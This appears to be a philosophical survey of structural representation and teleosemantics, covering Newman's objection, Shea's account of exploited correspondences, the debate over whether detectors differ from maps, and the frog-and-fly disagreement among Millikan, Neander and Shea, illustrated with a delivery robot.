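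However, the argument shows that the match between the slit and the track explains why the car's turns succeed, not that it causes them. The car turns because of the slit's shape, which would push the pin in exactly the same way on a different track, where the car would crash. Shea also points out that the car relies on two correlations: the pin's starting position must correlate with the car's, and the turning of the cogs must correlate with the distance travelled.

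### Newman's objection

Matches between structures are too easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman showed this in response to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), which held that people can know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman took this to mean that people know only that some relation exists which gives the world a certain structure. He objected that such knowledge tells us at most how many things the world contains.

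The proof is short. A relation, in the thin sense Russell used, is any set of ordered pairs, so "taller than" is the set of pairs in which the first person is taller than the second. The proof starts with any set of things with a relation *H*, and any set of vehicles with the same number of members.

1. Because the sets are the same size, there is a function *f* that pairs each vehicle with a different thing and leaves nothing out.
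2. Let *V* be the set of all pairs of vehicles (*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) for which *H*(*f*(*v*ᵢ), *f*(*v*ⱼ)) is true.
3. Then *V*(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) holds if and only if *H*(*f*(*v*ᵢ), *f*(*v*ⱼ)) holds, because that is how *V* was defined. So *f* is an isomorphism.

The proof works for any *H* and any pairing. With more vehicles than things, the same steps produce a homomorphism.

Shea illustrates the result with the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, a parade ground in London. However we pair the pebbles with the settlements, mountains and rivers of India, some relation among the pebbles will mirror the distances between those features. The Survey of India, which mapped the country for the colonial government, was still worth the effort because it produced sheets of paper on which people can easily see and measure the relation that mirrors distance.

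In his 2013 paper, Shea uses a music class to explain why the result seems so surprising. Parents and their children sit in a circle, and someone pairs each child with an adult at random. Even then, an operation on the adults mirrors moving to the next child on the left. It goes from an adult to the child paired with them, then one child to the left, then to the adult paired with that child. Anyone who followed this rule would seem to be hopping around the circle at random. If each child is instead paired with their own parent, and moving one child to the left always corresponds to moving one adult to the left, that correspondence is a real fact about the seating. Someone who could see only the children could use it to work out where the adults were.

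Some relation among the vehicles therefore trivially mirrors the target, but a particular relation need not. The five entries in the robot's plan form ten pairs, and each pair is either linked or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of links. Only 60 of them have the shape of a row, and only one matches the wing if each entry already stands for a particular room.

Russell replied to Newman in a letter of 24 April 1928. Philosophers have usually read it as a concession, though *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2018) argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the printed text. Votsis (2003) defends Russell's position in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, arguing that Newman never established that claims about structure are uninformative. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of the objection. If Russell claimed only that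 some relation or other exists, we learn only how many objects there are. But if his claim specifies a structure, we learn a good deal about how the objects are related, and the only open question is which object is which.

### Several ways to match the same pattern

Even when the relations on both sides are known, it can be unclear which object corresponds to which. The robot's plan of the wing matches the five rooms in two ways, because the row has the same structure from either end. The entry at one end can stand for the lobby or for the store, and the rest follow in order. The links and doorways alone don't determine which match is right.

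The number of matchings depends on how symmetrical the structure is. If the doors in the row were one-way and all led in the same direction, only one room would have no door leading into it, so there would be only one matching. With six rooms in a ring, the first entry can stand for any of the six rooms and the next entry for either of that room's neighbours. Those two choices fix the rest, so there are 6 × 2 = 12 matchings. Five rooms with no doorways between them can be matched in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, and so can five rooms that all have doorways to one another, because the relation doesn't distinguish one room from another in either case.

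Symmetry is a separate problem from Newman's, and reducing one does not reduce the other. Newman's construction gives a relation on the vehicles for each pairing of vehicles with things in the target, but pairings that differ only by a symmetry of the target give the same relation. The number of matchings for each relation, multiplied by the number of different relations, is therefore always the total number of pairings, which is 120 for five things and 720 for six.

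| Rooms | Ways to match a suitable plan | Different relations that Newman's construction gives |
|---|---|---|
| Five in a row, one-way doors | 1 | 120 |
| Five in a row, ordinary doorways | 2 | 60 |
| Six in a ring, ordinary doorways | 12 | 60 |
| Five with no doorways | 120 | 1 |

If a relation mirrors the row with one-way doors, its entries can be matched to the rooms in only one way. Yet no other structure of five things has more relations that mirror it.

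### Allowing only natural relations

The obvious reply to Newman is to exclude artificial relations like the one among the pebbles. Newman considered a version that admits only "real" relations. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. Suppose four events are named *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, and the required pattern relates *a* to each of the other three and relates no other pair. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces this pattern and is not fictitious in Newman's sense. He concluded that his opponents would have to distinguish important relations from trivial ones, and that they had no basis for doing so when all they knew about a relation was which things it held between.

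Theorists of content are in a better position than Russell was, because neuroscientists and engineers can examine the relations among vehicles directly. A theorist could reasonably say that having names from different alphabets is not a natural relation between events. But natural relations produce unwanted matches too. Any five pebbles of different weights can be matched with any five towns of different populations so that "heavier than" mirrors "more populous than". There is exactly one way to do this, because any two rankings of five items have the same structure, yet no one would conclude that the pebbles represent the towns.

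Shea objects that requiring naturalness on both sides would exclude too much, and that a theory needs a principled reason for excluding any relation. Research on neural networks has run into a similar difficulty. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, in that the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both. Psychologists had proposed that this task involves comparing the objects within each pair and then comparing the two answers. Researchers found no groups of units in the network that corresponded to these intermediate answers. When they rotated the activation space so that its axes ran along combinations of units, they found a correspondence that held when they intervened on the network.

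Many researchers now allow rotations and other linear mappings but no nonlinear ones, which may be too strict. Some small networks that learned to repeat sequences store a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the sequence in the vector's length, which a linear mapping would miss. But Sutter and colleagues proved that if any mapping is allowed, then under fairly general assumptions every network implements every algorithm. This resembles Newman's result. Linearity is a sensible working assumption because later layers can easily extract information in that form, but this justification depends on what the rest of the network can do with a pattern, not on whether the pattern is natural.

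### Requiring richer structure

Another reply is that real representations have much more structure than a row of five entries. The psychologist Randy Gallistel, whose view Shea discusses, requires a rich isomorphism, in which many operations on the representing side correspond to operations on the represented side.

Adding structure can greatly reduce the number of possible matchings by removing symmetry. If the plan also records which rooms have windows, and only the lobby has one, the row of five has one matching instead of two. In the ring of six, marking one room reduces the 12 matchings to 2, because the rooms can still be matched in either direction round the ring. Distances can remove symmetry too. Parcels weighing 1, 2 and 3 kilograms differ by 1, 1 and 2, so swapping the lightest and heaviest leaves the pattern of differences unchanged. Parcels weighing 1, 2 and 6 kilograms differ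 by 1, 4 and 5, so only one matching preserves the pattern. Attempts to align two networks' activation spaces without paired examples depend on similar irregularities.

Richness alone does not answer Newman's objection. If the target has fifty relations instead of one, the second step of the proof can define fifty relations on the pebbles, all using the same pairing. Richness helps only after someone has specified the relations among the vehicles. Fifty specified relations would then be very unlikely to mirror fifty relations in the world by chance, so a match would be evidence of some connection between the two structures. A theory of content still has to describe that connection.

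### Fixing some matches in advance

Alternatively, something other than structure could determine what some or all of the vehicles stand for. Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, holds that a homomorphism makes something only a potential representation, and that a causal or intentional mechanism determines its actual target. For the photograph of Judy, the mechanism is the camera. But an explanation of aboutness that relied on an intentional mechanism would be circular.

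Separating the target from the match also allows for error. Suppose the robot's plan lacks the link between the kitchen and the office, so that it no longer has the same structure as the wing. If a plan had to match the wing exactly to be about it, this one would not be a plan of the wing at all. But if something else determines that the plan is of the wing, and which entry stands for which room, then it is a faulty plan of the wing, right about nine of the ten pairs of rooms. Jacobson objects that similarity is ill-suited to giving representations conditions under which they are simply true or false. This seems right about the plan as a whole, whose accuracy is a matter of degree. But once each entry is assigned to a room, the presence or absence of each link is either correct or incorrect.

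Fixing a few matches can remove the symmetry. In the row of five, matching any one entry to its room settles the rest, unless the room is the kitchen in the middle. In the ring of six, two matches are enough if the rooms are neighbours but not if they are opposite each other. Where there are no doorways, the structure doesn't help, and the theorist has to fix four of the five matches. Something has to fix these matches, and if it is tracking, the theory has the same problems of disjunction and distance that tracking does.

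Fixing the matches does not answer Newman's objection either, because his proof works with any pairing, including the correct one. In Shea's example, vervet monkeys have one alarm call for eagles, one for leopards and one for snakes, so the matches are fixed. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so a relation among the three calls mirrors "higher than". Other relations among the calls mirror any differences in weight or speed. Yet there is no evidence that the monkeys learn anything about height from the calls. They respond to each call separately, and nothing they do depends on the relation that mirrors height. This is why most defenders of structural correspondence, as Williams reports, also require the system to use the correspondence.

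## When a correspondence does work for the system

The relation among the vervets' alarm calls that mirrors height doesn't affect what the monkeys do, whereas the delivery robot finds its way by following the links in its floor plan. Shea bases his account of content on this difference. He asks which of the countless correspondences between internal states and the world a system could use, and then which of those explain its success.

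### Exploitable and exploited correspondences

Suppose that a relation *V* on a system's internal states mirrors a relation *H* on external things. Shea calls the correspondence exploitable if

1. the system's processing is systematically sensitive to *V*, and
2. *H* and the things it relates are significant to the system, given the tasks it performs.

Sensitivity here is causal, so whether *V* holds must affect later processing. The sensitivity is systematic if *V* has the same kind of effect whichever states it relates. The robot's search program treats every link as one step, whether it joins the lobby to the post room or the office to the store. Doorways are significant to the robot because it must carry parcels through them.

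These conditions exclude most of the relations that Newman's proof supplies. The proof constructs *V* by working back from *H*, and there is usually no reason for any part of the system to respond to such a relation. Someone could use the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade as a map of India only if they already knew the distances between the towns, since nothing about the pebbles shows which of them stand in the relation. Shea therefore does not need a general theory of which relations are natural.

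An exploitable correspondence fixes content only if the system exploits it. For Shea, this means that the correspondence plays an unmediated part in explaining how the system performs its task functions, which are roughly the outcomes it reliably produces and that evolution, learning or design has helped to keep in place. A correspondence's part is mediated if it helps only because it correlates with another correspondence. Suppose that a pattern in a rat's brain matched differences in brightness across its enclosure even better than it matched distances. The match with distances would still explain how the rat finds its food, because the match with brightness could help only through brightness's correlation with distance. When a system exploits a correspondence in this sense, the fact that *V* holds between two internal states represents that *H* holds between the corresponding things.

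Real correspondences are rarely exact, so Shea allows approximate ones and proposes a rough test for choosing among them. The best candidate is the correspondence whose accuracy most affects the system's chances of success. In the wing with five rooms in a row, the robot can make 20 trips from one room to another, counting each direction separately. If someone deletes the link between the kitchen and the office, it can plan only 8 of them. If someone moves the five entries to different memory addresses but keeps the links intact, it can still plan all 20. By this test, the match between links and doorways is a better candidate than any match between addresses and rooms.

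Shea also applies the test to a 2016 experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues, in which people learned to adjust the silhouette of a bird until it matched a target. The birds varied in leg and neck length, and distances between patterns of brain activity corresponded to how far apart the birds were in both lengths combined. A better match with leg length alone would have helped people less, and a better match with the overall size of the image would hardly have helped. The test can still fail to decide between several correspondences, such as those based on two slightly different scales for converting brain activity into distance. Shea accepts that the content is indeterminate to that extent.

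### Five cases

Shea's main example is the rat's hippocampus, where each place cell fires when the rat is in a particular part of its enclosure. This is tracking, and a rat could use it to learn that pulling a lever in one corner brings food. As the rat explores, cells for nearby places come to activate one another, although neighbouring cells don't generally stand for neighbouring places. Later, when the rat is resting or about to set off, the cells fire in sequences that match routes through the enclosure, although the rat is not at those places. Some sequences lead to a spot where the rat has seen food but has never been.

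Shea supposes that the rat plans by comparing such sequences and taking the route with the shortest one. If so, later processing responds to co-activation, and the match between co-activation and nearness helps to explain how the rat reaches food efficiently from many starting points. The co-activation of two cells therefore represents that their two places are near each other. Tracking determines which place each cell stands for. In a square enclosure, the pattern of co-activation alone would not be enough to determine this, because eight rotations and reflections leave the layout unchanged. The pattern would therefore fit the enclosure in eight ways, only one of which agrees with where the cells fire.

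The supposition about planning can be tested. In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) imagine distorting the co-activation pattern in a rat that has learned a maze. If the rat exploits the match between the pattern and the maze, then the more the pattern is distorted, the worse the rat should get at finding food. They argue that the match, and not just the pattern in the brain, is a cause of the rat's success, since the same pattern could lead to food in one maze and to a dead end in another.

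The vervet calls fail Shea's first condition, and the correlation between each call and a predator is enough to explain why the monkeys' reactions are useful.

Honeybees come closer to exploiting a structural correspondence. A bee that has found nectar performs a dance that directs other bees to it, and the relations between dances systematically mirror the relations between directions. Unlike the order of the vervet calls, this system is useful. It lets a simple mechanism handle any number of directions, including new ones, and a slightly inaccurate dance still sends the bees roughly the right way. Shea nevertheless denies that the bees exploit the correspondence, because a bee that follows one dance does not compare it with another. The relation that mirrors directions holds between dances on different occasions, whereas the rat's place cells all contribute to a single choice of route.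 Shea says the dances have "organization", a term he takes from Peter Godfrey-Smith.

A pattern can also be physically real and easy to see, yet play no part in neural processing. Suppose that place cells for nearby parts of the enclosure had similar colours. An anatomist could read the enclosure's layout from the tissue, but the rat could not, because its neural processing does not respond to the colour of cells. The same may be true of the primary visual cortex, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, discusses the hypothesis that this layout merely saves energy by keeping strongly connected cells close together. If that is its only purpose, rearranging the cells would not affect vision as long as their connections stayed the same.

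Cummins's car, which steers by a slit in a card, doesn't meet Shea's conditions as originally described, because nothing makes reaching the end of the track the car's task. Shea imagines that someone designed the car to reach the end and gave it a mechanism that sets the pin to the right point on the card, so that it can get there from a range of starting positions. With these additions, the car exploits the match between the card and the track.

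But suppose the car constantly detected its location and moved the pin to the corresponding point on the card, instead of relying on its cogs. The card and the car's path would be the same. Yet on Shea's account the car would no longer exploit the correspondence, because it would not use distances along the card to work out where it was. Whether a system exploits a correspondence therefore depends on how its processing works, not just on the shape of an internal structure or the behaviour it produces.

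### Relations that the user creates

Shea developed his account partly from Gallistel's idea of a functioning isomorphism. A brain process has a functioning isomorphism with an aspect of the environment if the two have the same structure and the animal uses the match to adapt its behaviour, solving problems about the environment by operations in the brain. Gallistel's account is stricter than Shea's because it requires many corresponding operations. But it is also much more liberal in one respect, since it accepts what he calls indirect isomorphisms as well as direct ones. A direct isomorphism requires the representing material to have the same formal properties as what it represents, as when distance stands for distance. An indirect one exists only through an interpretive code, as when written numerals stand for weights even though no physical property puts the numerals in order.

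Shea objects that this would count a system that merely looks up a reaction to each symbol. Suppose the robot's parcels have stickers, and a table in its program sets the motor power at 10 per cent for a star, 20 per cent for a leaf and 60 per cent for a key. The relation "calls for more power than" then puts the stickers in the same order as the weights of the parcels. But this order consists entirely of the program's reactions. If reactions can create the relation, there will be a suitable relation whenever the reactions are appropriate, so the correspondence cannot help to explain why they are appropriate.

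Shea therefore requires *V* to exist independently of how later processing reacts to the individual states, but *V* can arise through learning. To a child who cannot yet count, the words "one", "two" and "three" are sounds in no significant order. Once the child has memorised the sequence, each word tends to bring the next to mind, which gives the child a relation to calculate with.

### Why correlation is not enough

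When two place cells activate together, the corresponding places are more likely to be near each other. Shea agrees that most exploited correspondences carry this kind of information, but argues that exploiting a structure is different from exploiting the information it carries. He therefore rejects the objection that the rat just exploits another correlation and that talk of structure adds nothing.

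His example is how the brain could judge distance from the angles of the eyes, which converge more when they focus on something near. Suppose one neuron's firing rate tracks the angle of the left eye and another's tracks the angle of the right. The difference between the two rates carries information about how far away the object is, and the brain can use it to guide a reaching hand. This difference is a relation between two vehicles, but it represents the distance of the object, not a relation between the eye directions that the vehicles represent. Co-activation, by contrast, represents a relation between the places that the two cells represent.

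Exploiting structure also has consequences that exploiting correlations may not have. A new place cell with no sensitivity to the rat's location could still stand for a place because of its co-activation with other cells. Since the relation means the same thing throughout the system, the system can also use it in many calculations. Suppose builders open a doorway between the robot's lobby and the store. The robot adds one link to its plan, and its search finds shorter routes for 6 of the 20 trips. A robot that instead used a table listing which room to enter next on each trip could do just as well in an unchanging building, but after this change it would have to acquire corrections to six entries separately.

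Shea thinks a system could exploit even a correspondence that carries no information. He borrows Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail carries no information about Churchill, but someone who noticed the likeness could use it to compare the distance between Churchill's eyes with the length of his nose. Similarly, brain activity might settle by itself into a repeating cycle of ten stages that happened to match ten stages in the life of a plant. The brain could then use the short intervals in its cycle to calculate the long ones in the plant's.

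This case is imaginary, and a correlation may soon develop in it. If learning preserves cycles that match and discards the rest, matching cycles will become more common than they would be by chance. But that correlation would exist because the match was useful, so it could not explain why the match was useful.

### Whether maps and detectors differ in kind

William Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) makes a stronger claim about structure, that detectors do not represent anything. Morgan (2013) sets out the argument in *Representations gone mental* in order to attack it. Ramsey asks what job a state has to do to count as a representation. The infrared sensor in an automatic tap turns the water on when hands approach, but the handle of an ordinary tap also turns the water on, and saying that the sensor represents hands does not help explain how the tap works. Exploiting a correlation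 is not enough either. Someone who plants a tree where it will give shade in the afternoon exploits the way its shadow depends on the sun's position, but need not use the shadow to find out where the sun is.

Ramsey accepts that internal models are representations because they stand in for what they model. On this view, the robot's floor plan is a representation, but its door sensor is not. He also thinks theories based on neural networks mostly describe detectors. If those theories are right, much of the talk of representation in cognitive science is left over from an earlier kind of theory.

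Morgan replies that the tree example counts equally against structural accounts of representation. The length of the shadow structurally corresponds to the height of the sun, so the person in the shade exploits a structural correspondence as well as a correlation. The example shows only that some uses are not representational. Morgan then argues that detectors are structural representations. He adopts a version of Gallistel's account on which one system represents another if the two structurally correspond, causal relations between them sustain the correspondence, and the first system guides behaviour towards the second. A detector can meet all three conditions. A car's oil light has only two states and a fuel gauge has many, but Morgan sees this as a difference in how finely they measure.

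Morgan's main biological example is the internal clock that follows the cycle of day and night. Gallistel counts such clocks as functioning isomorphisms, and Dretske counts them as representations because their function is to track the cycle. Somalian cavefish, which have lived in darkness for millions of years, have a clock with a 47-hour period that no longer responds to anything in the environment, so it doesn't qualify under either account. Plants have working clocks too, so Morgan concludes that structural representation is not distinctively mental. Artiga reports that Nirshberg and Shapiro, and Facchin, have also argued that detectors meet the conditions for structural representation.

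Gładziejewski and Miłkowski defend the difference with an altered thermostat. In an ordinary thermostat, a metal strip bends as the temperature changes and switches the furnace on or off. Similar temperatures produce similar shapes, so the shapes mirror the temperatures. In the altered one, the strip's shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C. The thermostat still works without the mirroring if each shape triggers the right furnace setting, whereas a map with its distances scrambled in this way would be useless.

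The comparison is not quite fair, because it guarantees that the furnace will react correctly to the new shapes but doesn't guarantee the same for the person using the map. A critic could also say that the altered shapes still mirror the temperatures if we order the shapes by the settings they trigger. But the furnace's reactions create this order, just as the robot's program created the order of the stickers, and Shea's account excludes it for the same reason. The oil light also fails Shea's conditions, since no part of the car's processing responds to the relation between the light's on and off states. Morgan's argument therefore works against Gallistel's account but not against Shea's.

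Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also point to a difference in what controls behavior. One person crosses a city by reacting to familiar landmarks, turning left at the church, for example. Another has never been there and follows a satellite navigation system. The surroundings control the first person's choices, while the navigation system's stored map largely controls the second's. A system guided by a stored map can also be used to plan trips, including ones nobody will ever make, because it does not simply react to its surroundings. Internal control describes many maps well, but it is not enough to separate them from detectors. Artiga notes that biological clocks can keep time for days without light, and that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski themselves allow for detectors that work offline. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also say that internal control is not sufficient for structural representation,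 which requires an exploited similarity as well.

Artiga thinks the two sides probably mean different things by "using a structural correspondence". He distinguishes five definitions, each stricter than the last.

| What the definition adds | A case that meets it | A case it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| A correspondence explains how the system succeeds by using its individual states | A cricket's cell that switches on when it detects a bat's ultrasound | Pebbles that happen to match a map |
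| The system also uses the relation among the states | A bee's learned association between yellow and nectar | The cricket's cell |
| Some component responds to that relation | Brain cells that fire in step to show that "yellow" and "round" belong to one object | The bee's association |
| The system performs several mathematical operations on the states | An insect's comparison of its current view with a stored view of a feeding place | The cells that fire in step |
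| The system can work offline | The rat's route planning | The insect's comparison |

The difference between the first two definitions explains much of the disagreement. Suppose the cricket's cell fires 50 times faster when it is on than when it is off, and an injection raises this to 100 times. The cricket will escape from bats as often as before if the cell still switches on at the right moments, so it does not use the relation between the two rates. The strength of the bee's internal connection, however, needs to match something about how colour and nectar are related. If a child paints every flower in a garden pink, the local bees will learn to associate pink with nectar, but the association will stop helping them find it when the paint wears off. An association with yellow that bees learn beside a field of sunflowers is more dependable because a stable causal link underlies it.

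Shea's account matches the third definition. Artiga doubts that any definition, including this one, can support the claim that exploiting structure makes something a clear case of representation. Loose definitions include simple detectors and associations, while strict ones add features, such as offline use, that might themselves explain why something is a clear case. For instance, when a rat plans a route, a natural reason to say it represents places is that it is not at them. The added features also don't always occur together, as the biological clocks show, so the strict definitions may not pick out a single natural kind.

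This is a good objection to using structure as the criterion for representation, but Artiga sets aside the question of what determines content. The rat's cells can work offline, but that doesn't explain why they represent nearness rather than some other relation. The match between co-activation and distance helps explain this, because without it a shorter firing sequence wouldn't indicate a shorter route.

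Cases may also range continuously from detectors to maps. In *Structural and Analog Representation*, Maley starts with an account of simple devices like liquid thermometers, extends it to more complex cases, and argues that it is also an account of structural representation. Shea's distinction can apply within this range. If a thermostat stored yesterday's reading and subtracted it from today's to decide how long to run the furnace, it would exploit a relation among its readings, although the strip would bend exactly as before.

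Theorists can accept the distinction without agreeing with Ramsey that detectors represent nothing. Miłkowski argues in *Madness Rather Than Method* that his co-author Gładziejewski should not claim that only structural representations are genuine. Shea likewise holds that tracking can fix content when it explains a system's success. The robot's sensor can therefore represent that a door is closed, even though only the links in the robot's plan represent how the rooms are connected.

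## Function and history: what a state is supposed to do

When a wardrobe in the corridor stops the delivery robot, the stop is a mistake only if the robot was supposed to do something else. Physics provides no standard for what a thing is supposed to do, but biology seems to, since a heart that has stopped beating is still supposed to pump blood. According to teleosemantics, a state's content depends on functions of this kind, that is, on what natural selection, learning or design has equipped the state, or the mechanism that uses it, to do.

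### Functions that can fail

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function. The usual explanation is that animals have hearts today because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping, whereas the noise made no difference. A diseased heart keeps its function even if it can't pump, because the function depends on what hearts did in the past. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that *Z* is the function of *X* if *Z* is a consequence of *X*'s being there, and *X* is there because it does *Z*. This formula is too broad. In an example Shea gives, a gas hose goes on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it, so the formula would make poisoning people the leak's function. Most teleosemanticists therefore require a history of selection, although some count learning as a form of selection. Recent history matters most, since an emu's wings no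 longer have the function of flight.

In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022) states the basic teleosemantic theory in terms of a producer, which generates a state *R*, and a consumer, which reacts to *R* with some behaviour *B*. On this theory, *R* has the content *C* if and only if *C* is the condition under which *B* will fulfil the consumer's function.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes Ruth Millikan's example of a beaver that slaps the water with its tail, which makes nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving fulfils its function only when there is danger nearby, so the splash means danger. If a beaver slaps its tail at a drifting log, *R* has occurred without *C*, and the splash is false. The splash can be false even if nothing is wrong with any of the beavers. It also doesn't have to be right most of the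 time, and neither does a vervet's alarm call. The splash doesn't have the disjunctive content "danger or drifting log", because hiding from logs never helped any beaver survive.

### The frog and the fly

A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and in its habitat such things are mostly flies. Fodor used this case against teleosemantics. He argued that if flies and small, dark, moving things always go together, snapping at one is just as adaptive as snapping at the other, so natural selection can't determine which of them the frog's visual state represents.

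The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. Pumping helped hearts spread and thumping did not, although every heart that pumped also thumped. But this does not settle the frog's case, because the fly's appearance and its food value both played a causal part, the first by triggering the tongue and the second by feeding the frog. A theorist still has to specify which part of this history determines content.

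In Millikan's theory, a state's content depends on the needs of its consumer, the system that uses the state. The frog's digestive system relies on the visual state, and in the past it benefited only when there was frog food where the tongue landed, so the content is *frog food*. Food seems a better candidate than light or retinal images, which don't nourish frogs. However, a frog that gets no retinal image catches no fly, so excluding the image from the conditions for success takes further argument. Success also requires that the fly carry no disease and that no hungry crow be nearby, but it is implausible that the state means *uninfected food with no crow nearby*.

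On Karen Neander's theory, a state's content depends on the mechanism that produces it. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutrients, and natural selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. The content is therefore *something small, dark and moving*. Neander deals with the distance problem by distinguishing means from ends. The frog responds to the object by responding to the light, and not the reverse, so the state represents the object. Error is still possible on this theory, though less common. For example, a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, may try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own leg.

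Shea looks for the correlation that best explains how the frog's snapping became an established behaviour. Correlations with flies and with nutritious flying objects explain it equally well, and he thinks nothing in such a simple system distinguishes between them. He calls the content "flyish". The content also includes a location, because different cells send the tongue to different places.

The three theories give different verdicts when someone flicks things past a frog:

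| | Content | Inedible pellet | Scrap of meat | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Error | Correct | Error |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Correct | Correct | Error |
| Shea | Something flyish at a particular place | Error | No clear answer | Error |

The disagreement partly reflects different explanatory aims. The content Neander assigns to the frog's visual states suits scientists who want to know how frogs pick out their prey. But Shea objects that it explains failure poorly. A toad that moves somewhere full of small, dark, moving things that are not food will do badly, even though its visual states are all correct on Neander's theory. Papineau makes the corresponding point about success. If the content is that there is an insect in a certain place, we can work out from it both that the frog will snap and when the snap will catch something.

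A story of Paul Pietroski's supports Neander's theory over Millikan's. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy the sensation, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red of the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Neander's theory, the state means *red*. On Millikan's, it means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, even though a kimu might not recognise a snorf and would eagerly join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag in the middle.

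Shea accepts that the state represents the snorf-free direction if the kimu are as simple as the systems his theory covers. He suspects that people resist this because they imagine the kimu having conscious experiences of red. He may be right, but on his view a kimu's state has a content that nothing in the kimu is sensitive to. The same choice arises for the robot that stopped for the wardrobe. Its sensor may have correctly detected a flat upright surface if content depends on what the sensor responds to, but it made an error if content depends on what makes stopping worthwhile.

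### Three ways to stabilise a behaviour

Shea's task functions set the standard of success for a whole system. The system must produce the outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant circumstances, and either someone designed it to do so or one of three processes has stabilised the outcome:

1. **Natural selection.** Mountain chickadees return to food they have hidden, and this helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce.
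2. **The persistence of an individual organism.** An *E. coli* bacterium swims straight until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It is still there to tumble partly because tumbling has taken it away from harm before.
3. **Learning from feedback.** A child claps, a parent smiles, and the child learns when to clap.

In the chickadee, all three processes favour the same outcome, because finding food also keeps the individual bird alive and teaches it to look again. They can also favour different outcomes. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres in its brain acquires a new task function, although pressing the lever doesn't help it survive and is an evolutionary disadvantage.

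All three processes lie in the past. Shea considers defining functions by what would benefit a system in the future, but rejects this because almost any behaviour would benefit it in some circumstances. A benefit that has not yet occurred also can't explain why the system behaves as it does now.

Learning is the process through which artificial systems can acquire task functions that do not depend on a designer's intentions. The delivery robot has no ancestors, and Shea restricts the second process to organisms, which continually rebuild themselves. Machines do get task functions from deliberate design, but these depend on what the designers had in mind, so they cannot be a source of underived content. The condition on learning does not require an organism or a designer. One of Shea's examples is a wheeled device that moves along a line towards a target position stored in its memory. The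 stored position changes at random from time to time, until the device happens to stop at a power source and recharge, which fixes the setting. From then on it returns to the power source from wherever it starts because it recharged there before, so reaching the power source has become its task function.

The delivery robot could acquire a function in a similar way if it adjusted its sensor's threshold according to how much time it lost. Stopping at closed doors would then get its function from the results of stopping. Shea points out that rewards can explain a person's habits whether or not anyone can explain why those rewards reinforce behaviour. By the same reasoning, the robot's learning could explain its habits even though an engineer decided that lost time should drive the adjustment, so that decision need not make the function derived.

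Training a network only to match target outputs may give it no function beyond producing such outputs, because the feedback depends on the outputs themselves, not on their effects in the world.

### What isomorphism adds to Millikan's theory

Millikan often describes correspondence as more basic than function. On her account, a true representation maps onto the world according to a rule, and function explains only how a representation can be false. Shea argues that function is more basic than correspondence.

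His example is the honeybee's dance, in which the number of waggles indicates how far away the nectar is. He compares two imaginary rules:

| Waggles | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

Rule A divides 300 metres by the number of waggles, while rule B has no obvious pattern. Both pair each dance with a different distance, so by Newman's argument both preserve some structure. Suppose bees had always flown the distances in rule B and had found nectar there often enough. Rule B would then give the content of the dances, because it would describe the conditions under which the bees' flights succeeded. Millikan accepts that a mapping can be this bizarre. Requiring an isomorphism therefore excludes nothing, because the history of successful flights determines the mapping, and that mapping automatically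 preserves some relation or other.

This protects Millikan's theory from Newman's objection, because the theory doesn't depend on isomorphism to determine content. Millikan also uses isomorphism to explain how new signals can have content, such as a dance at an angle that no bee has used before. Rule A extends to six waggles, which would mean 50 metres, whereas rule B is a list and does not extend to new cases. But on Shea's analysis, rule A extends because a mechanism treats all dances in the same systematic way and has helped bees to survive by doing so, and the mere existence of an isomorphism contributes nothing.

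Correspondence does contribute when the consumer uses a relation among the states, as the robot does when it follows the links in its floor plan. A theory can therefore use both function and correspondence, as Pain and Mann (2024) do in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*. They apply both to the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the predictions are wrong. They hold that the brain's models have content because they structurally resemble the world, and they apply Millikan's theory to the predictions and error signals that pass between the models.

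### Why the map is about the territory

Function can also explain why representation goes only one way. In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, who puts less weight on biology than most teleosemanticists, proposes that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. A map and its territory carry information about each other, but the map is about the territory because someone chose the marks on the map to fit the territory, and not the other way round. This explanation also does not rely on a map-reader, whose own thoughts would need explaining.

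Demski grants that the details may be complicated, and blueprints are one complication. Builders make a building fit its blueprint, yet the building is not about the blueprint. Millikan's theory handles such cases by allowing directive content, which is what a state has the function of bringing about. The bee's dance both indicates where there is nectar and directs other bees to go there.

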